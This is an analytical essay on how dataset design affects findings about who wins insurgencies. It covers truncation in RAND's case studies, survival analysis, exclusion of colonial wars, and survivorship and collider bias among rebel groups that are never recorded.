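Paul, Clarke and Grill chose the 30 finished wars on RAND's longer list that had begun most recently, covering 1978 to 2008. Every case therefore had a known result, but a war's chance of selection depended on its length. To qualify, a war that began in 2000 had to end within eight years, compared with 28 years for one that began in 1980.

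An invented example shows what this can do. Suppose that two wars begin at the start of every year for 20 years. In each pair, the rebels win one war after exactly four years and the government wins the other after exactly 16, so each side wins half of all wars. A researcher then collects every war that began and ended within the 20 years:

| Invented data | Began | Finished inside the window | Share of finished wars |
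|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels win after 4 years | 20 | 17 | 77% |
| Government wins after 16 years | 20 | 5 | 23% |

The researcher would conclude that rebels win three wars in four. The codes are all correct, and the error comes entirely from the 18 wars that had not finished, 15 of which the government would later win.

When Connable and Libicki write that insurgent victories come quickly, they mean the final phase, in which the government collapses. Measured from start to finish, the wars that governments won in their data lasted only somewhat longer than the wars governments lost. After ten years, 17 of the 28 wars that governments eventually won (61 per cent) were still being fought, compared with 13 of the 26 they eventually lost (50 per cent). After 16 years, 7 of the 28 and 4 of the 26 were still being fought.

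The difference in length between government wins and losses is much larger among the 30 wars in the window. By Paul, Clarke and Grill's dates, the median win took 12.5 years and the median loss took five. If wars are equally likely to begin in any year of a 30-year window, a war that lasts L years has a (30 − L)/30 chance of ending inside it. That is 58 per cent for the median win and 83 per cent for the median loss. A rough correction weights each war by 30/(30 − L), so a 20-year war counts three times because two others like it probably went unrecorded. This raises the government's success rate from 27 to 33 per cent. The window therefore favours the insurgents, but it explains only a small part of their lead.

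The correction assumes that the missing wars resemble recorded wars of the same length, and it cannot account for wars that last longer than 30 years. Two of the missing wars have since ended. The Sri Lankan government defeated the Tamil Tigers in 2009, one year too late to be counted, and the Taliban defeated the Afghan government in 2021.

The window also makes it hard to see change over time. Governments won five of the 13 wars that began before 1990 and three of the 17 that began later. Governments may have become weaker after the Cold War, but the same pattern would appear if long wars that began in the 1990s, and that governments would eventually win, were still under way in 2008. Thirty wars are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

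### Endings that did not last

A war that has ended may restart. IDOS reports that only 43 per cent of the endings in UCDP's data were followed by ten years of peace. The figure was 61 per cent after victories, 48 per cent after peace agreements, 47 per cent after ceasefires and 31 per cent after endings with no clear outcome.

These percentages include revolts by entirely new groups, so they don't measure how often a beaten group comes back. UCDP allows only one conflict over control of the government in each country, so it counts a new group's revolt as the old conflict restarting. Quinn and Hauenstein find that new groups cause 71 per cent of the recurrences that follow a government victory.

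Peru's Shining Path, a Maoist movement, did return after a defeat. Paul, Clarke and Grill record a government win in 1992. Connable and Libicki agree that Peru soundly defeated the movement that year, but add that it re-emerged about ten years later because the government had not dealt with the causes of the revolt. A coder can treat the revival as a second war, which keeps the 1992 victory, or treat the whole period as one war with a long pause, which removes the victory and extends the war from 12 years to more than 20. The first option seems more reasonable here, since the peace lasted a decade, but few datasets specify how long a pause must be before the next outbreak counts as a new war. UCDP requires a single calendar year with fewer than 25 deaths.

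The Taliban's record includes several reversals. The 30-case study lists an Afghan war of 1992–96, which the government lost to the Taliban, and another of 1996–2001, which the Taliban lost as the government. Someone coding the outcome in 2002 would have had good reason to call the Taliban defeated, but they took Kabul in August 2021. In their 2006 survey, Connable and Libicki rated the Taliban insurgency as only marginally competent. By the time they published in 2010, they had withdrawn that judgement and conceded that it may have been wrong even in early 2006, when the Taliban were preparing a surge of attacks.

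This reversal affects the predictors as well as the outcome. If a researcher updated the outcome in the 2006 table but left the predictors unchanged, the new row would show a marginally competent insurgency defeating a government backed by foreign armies. The row would look like evidence that competence matters little, but the competence rating would be 15 years old.

Years before Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, many observers thought it had in effect won the Syrian war. A coder who treated the war as over on that basis would have recorded a government victory. A coder using UCDP's rule would have treated it as ongoing for as long as the fighting killed at least 25 people a year. The death count is a cruder test than expert judgement, but coders who use it are less likely to record a lull as a victory.

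UCDP's written rules treat the collapse of the Afghan and Syrian governments as rebel victories, since rebels ousted both. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) defines the government as whoever controls the capital, so the winners become the government side in any later fighting. Kreutz gives Romania in 1989 as a precedent. The rebels overthrew Nicolae Ceausescu on 23 December and defeated his remaining forces two days later. The rebels were the government by then, so the final victory was technically the government's, but UCDP codes the conflict as a rebel victory.

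The Syrian case may still be too recent for the termination data. An ending is coded only after a quiet year, so the 2021 edition stopped at 2019, one year before the conflict data it was matched to. The current edition, version 4-2024, is matched to conflict data that run to 2024. If it follows the same practice, its last endings date from 2023, so it would include the fall of Kabul but not the end of Syria's war. If Syria's ending is added, the entry may not identify the winner. The 2021 codebook lists "Syrian insurgents" as one actor because UCDP could not always attribute the violence to particular organisations.

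### Using unfinished wars

Survival analysis includes each war for as long as it was observed, so unfinished wars are neither dropped nor counted as failures for the rebels. Medical researchers developed the method for studies that end while some patients are still alive. A war that was five years old at the cut-off counts as having lasted its first five years, then leaves the calculation without being assigned an outcome.

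Wars can end in several ways, and one ending rules out the others, so the method has to follow all of them together. Statisticians call these competing risks. The researcher divides time into steps and, for each step and each type of ending, calculates

chance of that ending in the step = chance of still fighting when the step begins × (wars that end that way in the step ÷ wars still under observation)

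Adding up the steps gives the chance that a war will have ended in that way by a certain age.

In the invented example, researchers observed 34 of the 40 wars for at least four years, and the rebels won 17 of those in the fourth year. The chance of a rebel victory is therefore 17/34, or one half. Five of the remaining wars stayed under observation for 16 years, and the government won all five. The chance of a government victory is the half of wars that continued past the fourth year multiplied by 5/5, which is again one half. The method therefore gives the true split, whereas the earlier estimate from the same data was three rebel victories in four.

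Connable and Libicki publish the number of wars still active at two-year intervals, which is enough to apply the method to their 89 cases. If a war that leaves observation during an interval counts for half of it, the results are:

| Status of the war | After 10 years | After 16 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has won | 13% | 26% | 36% |
| Insurgents have won | 15% | 27% | 34% |
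| Mixed outcome | 14% | 19% | 24% |
| Still going on | 57% | 28% | 6% |

In this dataset, the two sides win almost equally often with or without the unfinished wars. Including those wars has a slightly larger effect on duration, raising the estimated median length of an insurgency from the published ten years to a little over 11, because some of the wars that were young in 2006 would go on for much longer.

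The calculation assumes that an unfinished war has the same prospects as other wars that reached the same age. That would be wrong if, for example, wars were unfinished in 2006 because foreign troops were keeping weak governments in power, as they were in Afghanistan. The calculation also assumes that wars from the 1990s will end at the same rates as wars from the 1950s, and that recorded endings are final. The estimates for very long wars rest on little data, since only seven of the 89 wars were still under observation after 30 years.

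Survival analysis also needs the unfinished wars to be in the table, so it cannot correct the results of the 30-case study.

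## Which wars are counted as cases

To be included in RAND's 30-case study, a war had to begin and end within a set period and meet criteria for how many people died, which side the dead belonged to and what kind of violence it was. Other researchers use different criteria, so two datasets on insurgency can cover quite different wars.

### Deaths, tactics and power

| Collection | Deaths required | Losses on each side | Other conditions |
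|---|---|---|---|
| UCDP | 25 in a calendar year | No minimum | Organised opponent, dispute over territory or political power |
| RAND, 89 cases | 1,000 in total and 100 a year on average | 100 killed, including civilians whom rebels attacked | No coups, countercoups or insurrections |
| Lyall and Wilson | 1,000 battle deaths | 100 casualties | Rebels mainly used guerrilla warfare, war over by the end of 2005 |

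Suppose a guerrilla war kills 80 fighters a year for 30 years, 2,400 in all, with heavy losses on both sides. UCDP would record it as active throughout. Lyall and Wilson would include it once it ended. RAND would leave it out because the yearly average is below 100.

Because RAND uses average deaths per year, whether a war qualifies can depend on its recorded dates. About 3,500 people died in the Northern Ireland conflict. RAND's 71-case study dates it to 1969–1999, which gives about 113 deaths a year. If a coder instead dated its end to 2007, when the British army closed its operation there, the average would fall to about 90 and the war would not qualify.

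The minimum number of deaths required on each side separates wars from massacres, in which one side does nearly all the killing. It also excludes rebellions that an army crushes while losing few of its own soldiers.

Some rebels start as guerrillas and later fight open battles, as in Vietnam. Lyall and Wilson include such a war only if the guerrilla phase lasted longer than the conventional one. RAND's 71-case study has no such rule, and it found that governments won only when they were strong enough to force the rebels to fight as guerrillas by the decisive phase. Rebels who could fight in the open to the end therefore always won in RAND's data. Lyall and Wilson's rule excludes many of these wars, so, other things being equal, it should make governments look more successful than they would in a set that included every kind of rebellion.

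Applying the rule also requires judgement. Lyall and Wilson count the Chinese Nationalists' defeat in 1945–49 as a loss to insurgents, although the Communists won the war's last campaigns with large regular armies.

Arreguín-Toft counts only wars in which one side had a tenfold advantage in power, so his list excludes a rebel army that nearly matches the government but can include a war between a large state and a small one. Lyall and Wilson object that his list pools four types of conflict. They make a similar complaint about UCDP's list and about Fearon and Laitin's, which combines guerrilla wars with conventional wars and attempted coups. A coup can succeed or fail within days depending on which officers join it, while a guerrilla war can depend for years on whether villagers inform on the rebels. If the causes of success differ this much, an average over both kinds of conflict may not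 describe either one accurately. Lyall and Wilson accept that pooling makes sense for some purposes.

In a 2004 article on the definition of civil war, Sambanis argued that researchers cannot measure civil war without some ad hoc rules for when it starts, when it ends and how it differs from other violence. When he repeated the same analysis with different lists of civil wars, the estimated causes changed, and the results on why wars continue changed more than the results on why they begin. Studies of outcomes may be sensitive to the choice of list too, because they also depend on deciding when a war ended.

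### From 127 conflicts to 59

RAND's three datasets are all based on Fearon and Laitin's list of 127 conflicts and use the same death thresholds. According to Fabius Maximus, the 51 conflicts that RAND dropped were coups or spontaneous insurrections. If all 51 came from the original list, RAND kept 76 of its conflicts and added 13, for a total of 89.

The 71-case study kept the 30 wars of *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* and added 41 earlier ones. Its main statistical tests used 59 of the 71. The government's success rate was 27 per cent in the 30 wars and 47 per cent in the 59. The rate was higher because the research team added older wars, many of which governments won, and then left some of the older defeats out of the tests, not because governments had started beating rebels more often.

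Researchers who reuse a list of cases save years of work, but they also inherit the first team's decisions. *More Data, New Problems* (2018), an article on research into terrorism and insurgency, warns that scholars tend to choose questions that suit the data they can easily get. It also criticises "conceptual stretching", or applying a category to cases it fits poorly. RAND reduced that risk by removing the coups. Its 89-case study also has an appendix of insurgencies that Connable and Libicki did not examine and another called "Unavoidable Ambiguities", which make their choices easier to dispute.

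The cases in the 71-case study represent, at most, insurgencies that killed enough people to qualify and had ended by 2010. The study's description of them as "perfectly representative of the modern history of insurgency" is therefore too strong.

### How much the lists overlap

Lyall and Wilson checked how many of the conflicts in each of their four source datasets appear in their own:

| Source dataset | Share of its conflicts that Lyall and Wilson include |
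|---|---|
| UCDP | 76% |
| Fearon and Laitin | 76% |
| Political Instability Task Force | 48% |
| Correlates of War, civil wars | 45% |

The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government, studied why states collapse. Its list of internal wars includes genocides and abrupt regime changes as well as rebellions, so a low overlap is to be expected. The 76 per cent overlap with Fearon and Laitin's list is more informative, because RAND filtered the same list for much the same purpose. Lyall and Wilson included about 97 of its 127 conflicts, whereas RAND seems to have kept 76 conflicts. Unless the two teams divided the wars differently, Lyall and Wilson must have counted as guerrilla wars at least 20 or so of the conflicts that RAND rejected. The true number is probably higher, because Lyall and Wilson also dropped unfinished wars that RAND kept.

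Of the wars in Lyall and Wilson's table, 135 (47 per cent) appear in none of the four datasets. Much of this gap arises because three of the four concentrate on the years after 1945, while Lyall and Wilson include 105 wars from before 1900. They included a war only if the record was clear about how the rebels fought and how many people died. This makes the individual entries more reliable, but it favours well-documented wars.

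A reader cannot compare Lyall and Wilson's entries for those 135 wars with the four sources. If they misdated a colonial war of the 1840s or misjudged its result, the mistake would be harder to find than one about the Vietnam War. Their claim that incumbents used to win about 80 per cent of the time depends largely on these less familiar wars.

### The wars that RAND removed

The 71-case study includes a case history for every war, but RAND removed 12 of the wars before the main analysis. It says that 11 of them ran "against the tide of history", by which it means the end of colonial rule and of apartheid, and that the twelfth had an indeterminate outcome. Comparing the case histories with the study's map of the remaining 59 wars shows which ones it removed:

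- **Britain's wars** in Palestine, Kenya and Cyprus
- **France's wars** in Indochina and Algeria
- **Portugal's wars** in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique
- **Wars over white-minority rule** in Rhodesia, South Africa and Namibia
- **La Violencia** in Colombia (1948–58), which must be the indeterminate case because it was neither a colonial war nor a war over apartheid

Britain defeated the Mau Mau in Kenya. In the other ten wars over colonial or white-minority rule, the incumbent gave up the territory or handed over power, so RAND's own coding rule points to a government loss. Paul, Clarke and two colleagues, who also wrote the 71-case study, support this reading in *Moving Beyond Population-Centric Vs. Enemy-Centric Counterinsurgency* (2016), where they acknowledge Kenya as a win and call it an exception among the excluded wars.

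Restoring the 11 wars lowers the government's success rate:

| Wars counted | Government won | Government lost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 59 that RAND analysed | 28 | 31 | 47% |
| The 11 removed wars | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| All 70 | 29 | 41 | 41% |

Cyprus is the least certain of the ten losses. The rebels wanted union with Greece and got an independent state instead, and Britain kept two military bases. Counting Cyprus as a British win would raise the success rate for all 70 wars to 43 per cent.

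Removing the 11 colonial cases has a larger effect on comparisons over time, because all of them began before 1978. If the outcomes in the 30-case study carried over unchanged, governments won 20 of the 29 earlier wars that RAND kept, or 69 per cent. With the 11 restored, they won 21 of 40, or about 53 per cent. For wars that began in 1978 or later, the figure is 27 per cent either way. Leaving out the colonial cases therefore makes the decline in government victories look much steeper.

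RAND removed the anti-colonial wars because, it argues, counterinsurgency did not decide them. Empires were losing their legitimacy everywhere, and Portugal or France would have had to leave eventually, however well its troops behaved. If so, including these wars would make useful practices look useless. RAND was also writing for the US defence department, which wanted advice for future wars and was unlikely to be defending a colony.

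RAND removed these wars because of an explanation of how they ended. This is a problem because the study was meant to find out how far a government's conduct decides the outcome, and a war that a government fought well and still lost is evidence that conduct is not enough. Paul and colleagues openly base the exclusion on the premise that the practices they recommend did not bring success in these wars, where colonialism's failing legitimacy had all but settled the result.

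This weakens the case for the 71-case study's scorecard of good and bad practices. The scorecard matches the outcomes of 59 wars perfectly, but RAND had already excluded the wars most likely to break that match. If all ten colonial and apartheid losses had more good practices than bad, and Kenya did too, governments with positive scores would have won 29 of 39 wars, or 74 per cent, instead of all of them. That is the worst case for positive scores, because some of the ten governments were very repressive and may well have had negative scores, which would mean the scorecard classified them correctly. RAND published the data for all 71 wars in a spreadsheet, so anyone can test the scorecard on the excluded wars.

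RAND also dropped Kenya, where Britain won, so it did not simply discard inconvenient defeats. Paul and colleagues argue that the case supports the exclusion, because Britain granted Kenya independence within a few years of winning. But if a defeat and a victory followed by independence both show that colonial rule was doomed, it is hard to see what result could have counted against the argument.

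Malaya is a harder case for RAND. The war there (1948–55 in RAND's dating) also began as a revolt against British rule, but RAND kept it in the analysis as a government win. Paul and colleagues explain that by the decisive phase Britain was handing authority to a local government and no longer fighting to keep control. That is true, but the handover was also one of Britain's main ways of weakening the rebellion, since it took away much of the rebels' reason to fight. Malaya therefore qualified for the analysis partly because of a policy that helped Britain win. If Portugal had made the same offer in Angola in 1965 and the rebellion had faded, the same reasoning would have put Angola in the analysis as a government win.

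RAND kept other wars in which events outside the government's control were decisive. Its core set includes the war in Bangladesh, then East Pakistan, where the Indian army invaded in 1971 and defeated the Pakistani forces fighting the Bengali rebels. The scorecard accounts for such events by listing a foreign professional army fighting for the rebels as one of the 11 "bad practices", although this is not something the government does. RAND could have treated the decline of colonial rule in the same way and given each affected government a bad mark. Lyall and Wilson similarly keep wars of foreign occupation and record the occupation as a predictor. Their finding that occupiers did worse after the First World War depends on including those wars.

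A better rule would exclude wars in which the government's aim at the outset was to preserve colonial or white-minority rule. A coder could apply that rule without knowing who won. It would remove the same 11 wars and probably Malaya as well. The findings would then be explicitly limited to other kinds of war, and would not support the stronger claim that good practice determines who wins insurgencies in general.

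La Violencia was mainly a conflict between supporters of Colombia's two large parties, whose leaders ended it by agreeing to share power. RAND named no winner in this case, although it had named one for each of the ten mixed endings in its 30-case study. One war makes little difference to the totals, but treating those ten the same way would have removed a third of that study's cases.

### One war or several

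Once a conflict qualifies, researchers must decide how many cases to count it as. RAND's 30-case study counts three wars in Afghanistan, the first against the Soviet-backed government (1978–92) and the others in 1992–96 and 1996–2001. It codes all three as government losses, and the rebels who won each of the first two wars formed the government that lost the next one.

Nicaragua and the Congo each have two rows, all government losses, so these two countries and Afghanistan account for seven of the study's 22 losses. If each of the three had a single row, coded as a loss, governments would have won 8 of 26 conflicts (31 per cent) instead of 8 of 30 (27 per cent). The change is modest, and splitting the wars is easy to defend because the government, the rebels and their foreign backers all changed between wars. But the rows are not independent tests in the way that wars in Peru and Turkey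 are, since one Afghan war helped to cause the next.

Splitting by rebel group can have a larger effect. Lyall and Wilson record a draw for Colombia's settlement with M-19, although a much larger rebel group, the FARC, was still fighting the same government when their data ended in 2005. If they had treated Colombia as a single case, the war would have been unfinished and their own rule would have excluded it. Splitting lets researchers use more evidence, but it can give a government credit for settling with a small group while a larger one remains undefeated.

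A single row for a war can obscure differences in how the insurgent groups fared, as Angola shows. Tufts University's *Angola*, a case study of the country's civil war, describes three movements, the MPLA, the FNLA and UNITA, that fought one another as well as the Portuguese. Portugal left, so a row for the independence war records an insurgent victory, but only the MPLA went on to govern from the capital. The FNLA and UNITA, which had also helped to end Portuguese rule, were soon at war with the new government. RAND gives that later war its own row, under UNITA's name, and ends it in 2002, when UNITA stopped fighting after its leader's death. UNITA is therefore on the losing side in that row, although it was on the winning side in the independence war.

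The predictors are also hard to code. The three Angolan movements had different foreign backers and different bases, so a coder who gives the war one row must either combine their support or choose the movement that seems most important. If the coder chooses the MPLA because it took power, the outcome has influenced the entry for foreign support, and that support will look more effective than it was for Angolan rebels in general. A coder who uses three rows must decide whether the FNLA won, since the war achieved independence but left the FNLA out of power. UCDP publishes a version of its data with one row for each pair of government and rebel group. This keeps each group's features separate, but the same government, fighting in the same country in the same years, then appears several times as if it were several cases.

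## Rebellions that never enter the record

Researchers can debate whether Angola's independence war needs one row or three because all three movements lasted long enough to become well known. Many rebel groups do not last that long. An informer may lead the army to a group's camp, for example, and the army may destroy the group before it has killed enough people to qualify for a dataset. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole population by the members that lasted long enough to be recorded. It is a kind of truncation, and survival analysis cannot correct it because the groups that failed early have no row in the table.

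RAND's 30-case study left out long wars because of its time window, and survivorship bias leaves out short ones. Both omissions tend to remove government victories, so either can make insurgents look more successful than they were.

### Sixteen groups in Uganda

In *How Insurgency Begins*, the political scientist Janet Lewis tried to identify every rebel group that had formed in Uganda since 1986, the year President Yoweri Museveni seized power, including groups that had failed too early to appear in most histories. She interviewed former rebels and people who had fought them. She found 16 groups, of which four became viable threats to the government: the Lord's Resistance Army, the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces. The government destroyed the other 12 or forced them across a border before any of them had held a base in Uganda for more than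 a month or two.

| Source | Ugandan rebel groups since 1986 | Viable threats among them |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 16 | 4 (25%) |
| UCDP/PRIO | 7 | At most 4 (57%) |
| Correlates of War | 1 | 1 (100%) |

A researcher using Lewis's list would conclude that one in four new rebel groups becomes a serious threat. With UCDP/PRIO, the conflict dataset that UCDP produces with the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the researcher could conclude that more than half do. With Correlates of War, the researcher would conclude that every group does, because that dataset lists only the LRA and omits the other three viable groups and the 12 that failed early. None of the 16 groups overthrew Museveni, so the share of Ugandan rebel groups that seized power is zero in all three lists, despite the omissions.

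Lewis explains why rebellions that fail early are hard to find. New groups are usually small and badly armed, and even a weak government can destroy one if a few villagers reveal where it is. New groups also tend to form in remote areas with few journalists, and the main datasets rely on deaths reported in the news. Many do not yet have a name, and UCDP includes a group only if it has declared one.

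Lewis's evidence covers one country in detail, and she applies her argument mainly to the countryside of weak states. Datasets may miss fewer groups in strong states, because people who expect the police to find them are less likely to start a rebellion. Lewis may also have missed some Ugandan groups that left no trace even in local memory. If so, the failure rate was higher than 12 in 16.

The gap affects much of the research on civil war. Lewis reviewed ten leading journals from 2003 to 2019 and found 189 statistical studies of how civil conflicts begin, persist or recur. Of these, 147 relied on UCDP/PRIO, Correlates of War, Fearon and Laitin's list or Sambanis's. Most research on who wins, including RAND's, draws on the same sources.

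### Wider counts

Lewis also listed 83 armed groups active in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. Gjerløw, who reviewed her book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports that only 32 per cent of them appear in the UCDP/PRIO dataset. About 56 groups are missing, even though its threshold of 25 deaths in a year is among the lowest in use.

Some groups are missing from the record at first because they start slowly. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* (2025), an article on how rural rebellions begin, reports that about 42 per cent of the groups that went on to fight large civil wars killed fewer than 25 people in their first year. Outsiders often mistake such violence for ordinary crime. The Islamist insurgency in northern Mozambique began with months of small, unclaimed attacks, which the government dismissed as banditry. If the army had broken up the group at that stage,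 the attacks might have been remembered locally as the work of a gang.

The three main case studies in *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* are the Chinese Communists, the Viet Minh and Fidel Castro's movement in Cuba. All three won, which is one reason historians know so much about their obscure early years. They show that a movement can start small and win, but not how often that happens.

The political scientist Iris Malone collected data on armed groups around the world between 1970 and 2012, including those not deadly enough for the usual datasets. *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War* (Rubin and Malone 2024) uses 1,274 of her cases, each pairing one armed group with the state it fought. Only 260 (20 per cent) reached 25 battle deaths in any year, and 78 (6 per cent) reached 1,000.

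Those percentages depend on how many small groups the researcher finds. Malone's 2018 outline of her project, in *Insurgency Formation and Civil War Onset*, had 963 groups, a quarter of which became full insurgencies. The list had grown to 1,582 groups in her finished dissertation (Malone 2019). A quarter of 963 is about 240, which is close to the 260 in the later article. The definitions may not match exactly, but the number of groups that grew into insurgencies seems fairly stable across counts, while the number that did not is much less certain.

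Lists of terrorist groups have the same problem. In 1992, before global datasets existed, David Rapoport made the widely repeated estimate that perhaps 90 per cent of terrorist groups last less than a year. Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, checked this estimate against eight datasets. The share of groups that lasted a year or less ranged from 25 to 74 per cent, with an average of 52. It was 25 to 28 per cent in the three datasets with around 600 groups each, and 68 to 74 per cent in the three with more than 2,000.

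The smallest and largest lists differ mainly in how many short-lived groups they include. Of the 648 groups in Jones and Libicki's list, about 160 lasted a year or less and 490 lasted longer. Miller's list covers a slightly longer period and has 2,437 groups, of which about 1,730 lasted a year or less and 710 lasted longer. It has around ten times as many short-lived groups as Jones and Libicki's list, but only about one and a half times as many longer-lived ones.

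Phillips thinks the smaller lists probably missed short-lived groups, but he warns that the larger ones may contain groups that never existed. A group that claims one attack under a false name can appear as a separate organisation that vanished within the year. Some lists also include drug cartels. A researcher who tries to correct survivorship bias by adding every name in the newspapers can end up with too many early failures.

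### What the missing groups do to the victory rate

The effect on the rebels' success rate follows from a simple identity:

P(win) = P(win | recorded) × P(recorded) + P(win | unrecorded) × P(unrecorded)

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". The first product is the chance that a group is recorded and wins, and the second is the chance that it goes unrecorded and wins. A dataset supplies only P(win | recorded).

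In RAND's 89-case study, insurgents won 36 per cent of finished wars. Suppose that this is the success rate of recorded groups, that 32 per cent of all groups are recorded, as in Lewis's African data, and that none of the others won. The success rate for all groups is then 0.36 × 0.32, or about 12 per cent. The result changes if some unrecorded groups won, or if the share of recorded groups is closer to the 20 per cent in Malone's data:

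| Unrecorded groups that won | All groups that won, if 32% are recorded | All groups that won, if 20% are recorded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 7% |
| 5% | 15% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% | 15% |
| 20% | 25% | 23% |
| 36% | 36% | 36% |

None of these figures estimates how often rebels win, because the inputs describe different things. The 36 per cent is a share of wars, while the 32 and 20 per cent are shares of armed groups, and one war can involve several groups. RAND's death threshold is also higher than UCDP's, so RAND's wars represent an even smaller share of all groups. Lewis's region has many weak states and remote areas, so the usual datasets may capture more of the groups that form elsewhere.

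The table is more useful for showing what determines the size of the error. Rearranging the identity gives

P(win | recorded) − P(win) = P(unrecorded) × [P(win | recorded) − P(win | unrecorded)]

A conflict dataset overstates rebels' chances of winning whenever the groups it leaves out win less often than the groups it includes. The overstatement grows with the share of groups left out and with the gap between the two win rates.

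Whether this matters depends on the question. A government facing an established guerrilla army may reasonably compare itself with other governments in the same position and leave out the rebellions that failed early. Those early failures are needed to estimate a new rebel group's chance of success. A government looking for the best way to stop a new group needs them too, because the RAND datasets cover only wars in which the authorities failed to stop the rebels at the start. Those datasets lack evidence such as the Ugandan government's quick successes against 12 groups.

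### How missing groups distort predictors

Survivorship bias can also make a useless feature look harmful or a useful one look unimportant. In a hypothetical set of 400 rebel groups, half are well organised, and half of both the organised and the disorganised groups have sanctuary. Organised groups win 40 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent, whether or not they have sanctuary. Groups with neither organisation nor sanctuary collapse or win so quietly that nobody records them. Among the recorded groups, those with sanctuary therefore win 25 per cent of the time and those without it 40 per cent, so sanctuary looks harmful although it has no effect.

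| Invented groups | Number | Winners | In the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised, with sanctuary | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| Organised, without sanctuary | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| Disorganised, with sanctuary | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| Disorganised, without sanctuary | 100 | 10 | No |

Among all 400 groups, 25 per cent win, both with sanctuary (50 of 200) and without it (50 of 200). In the record, groups with sanctuary also win 25 per cent of the time. But the only recorded groups without sanctuary are the organised ones, which win 40 per cent of the time. A researcher comparing the two recorded rates would conclude that sanctuary reduces the chance of victory, although it has no effect.

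Statisticians call this collider bias. Two features that are unrelated among all groups become related among recorded groups, because each makes a group more likely to be recorded. Recorded groups without sanctuary therefore tend to be well organised, and their organisation, rather than their lack of sanctuary, produces the victories.

Comparing only groups that are similarly organised would solve the problem here, since 40 per cent of organised groups win with or without sanctuary. But this requires researchers to have measured organisation, ideally as it was before the war. Blaxland (2018), in *Insurgents, Incubation, and Survival*, a dissertation on how rebels prepare for war, points out that the standard datasets have no variable for the period before large-scale fighting.

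The bias can also run in the opposite direction, depending on how groups enter the record. If the dataset included only groups with both advantages, every group in it would have sanctuary, so nobody could measure the effect of sanctuary.

Insurgent groups with foreign sponsors are much more likely to enter the record. In Rubin and Malone's data, 169 of the 328 groups with a foreign sponsor (52 per cent) reached 25 deaths in a year, compared with 91 of the 946 without one (10 per cent). Sponsored groups make up about a quarter of all groups but 65 per cent of those above the threshold. Some of this difference may arise because groups that last longer have more time to find a sponsor, or because sponsors choose groups that would have grown anyway. But aid often arrives early enough to affect which groups enter the record. Rubin and Malone cite another dataset in which 81 of 126 sponsored groups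 that fought civil wars had received support before they reached 25 deaths.

The unsponsored groups that enter the record may be unusually strong in other ways, like the organised groups without sanctuary in the invented example. They include Peru's Shining Path and Nepal's Maoists, both of which Rubin and Malone list among the deadliest and most durable insurgencies. The Palestinian Abu Nidal Organization never reached the threshold, despite substantial help from Egypt, Iraq and Libya. A dataset of recorded wars would compare sponsored rebels with Shining Path but leave out the Abu Nidal Organization.

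Suppose that every group above the threshold had the same 36 per cent chance of winning and that no group below it won. The recorded wars would show no difference between sponsored and unsponsored groups. But among all groups, about 19 per cent of sponsored groups would win, compared with 3 per cent of unsponsored ones. The recorded wars can show only whether sponsorship is associated with victory after a group has grown past the threshold, so they leave out any help sponsorship gives a group in reaching that size.

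The same problem affects Connable and Libicki's claim that rebels seldom survive without sanctuary. Testing it properly would require a list of new groups with and without sanctuary, including those that failed in their first weeks. The 89-case study can compare rebels' survival times only in wars that were already deadly enough to qualify.

Ethnicity's apparent role in rebellion changes once groups that failed early are included. Lewis (2017), in *How Does Ethnic Rebellion Start?*, found that ethnic mobilisation was unimportant when Ugandan rebel groups first formed but mattered to what happened to them afterwards. Groups formed in both ethnically mixed and uniform areas. She argues that favourable rumours about the rebels spread more easily through the kinship networks of uniform areas, so fewer villagers there informed on them. A dataset of only the surviving groups would show rebellions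 concentrated in those areas, and a researcher could wrongly infer that people rebel because of ethnic grievances.

Even when a dataset includes a group, starting its record too late can distort a predictor. The LRA formed in 1988, but Correlates of War dates its conflict to 1993. According to Lewis, the LRA began as a small group with few weapons that tried to win over villagers with songs and friendly contact, and only later became notorious for massacres and abductions. Renamo in Mozambique and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia were also gentler with civilians when they first emerged. If coders describe such groups by their later conduct, the data will link survival with brutality, even though the groups survived their weakest period while treating civilians better.

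Early failures also include rebellions that seemed to have favourable conditions. Che Guevara's Bolivian campaign of 1967 had mountains and jungle to hide in, five international borders, local sympathisers, widespread poverty and a weak government as its opponent. Blaxland recounts that it ended within a year, with Guevara dead. He had only about 50 fighters, and the fighting killed far fewer than the 1,000 people that RAND's rule requires. Leaving out cases like this removes evidence that favourable conditions are not enough for a rebellion to succeed.

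Blaxland argues that Guevara failed because he had not prepared. In data on 120 insurgencies since 1945, he finds that groups that prepared longer fought longer wars. But a group that the police discover while it is still preparing never fights a war, so it has no war length to analyze. Longer preparation may strengthen rebels who reach open fighting, but it may also give the authorities more time to find them. Blaxland's data omit the groups caught while preparing, so they can make long preparation look safer than it is.

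### Successes that leave little trace

Some rebels are missing from the datasets because they succeeded quickly or with few deaths. In 2001 ethnic Albanian rebels fought the government of Macedonia for about six months, and the war ended with an agreement to change the constitution and give Albanians more rights. Under the rule RAND used for its 89 cases, such a concession could count as a government loss. But the war killed a few hundred people at most, too few to meet RAND's or Lyall and Wilson's death threshold. Governments can also concede before the violence becomes serious, and some rebels may win local control because the state chooses not to fight for a remote district.

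The definition of insurgency as a protracted struggle excludes quick successes as well as quick failures. That is reasonable in a study of long wars, but it means the study cannot show how often a threat of rebellion works.

Nobody appears to have counted these quick successes the way Lewis counted early failures. The datasets probably miss few complete victories, since a group that takes over a country or founds a new one becomes famous however few people it killed. Partial successes are easier to miss. For example, a village militia that frightens off the tax collector may get what it wanted without anyone outside the district hearing of it.

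The record almost certainly overstates the chance that a new rebel group will take power or win independence. For quick successes to offset early failures completely, unrecorded groups would have to win as often as recorded ones, which is 36 per cent of the time by RAND's figure. That is very unlikely. The evidence is strongest for weak states, and the size of the error is unknown. If victory includes any concession, the record may overstate or understate the chance of success, because nobody knows how many small groups won something without a war.

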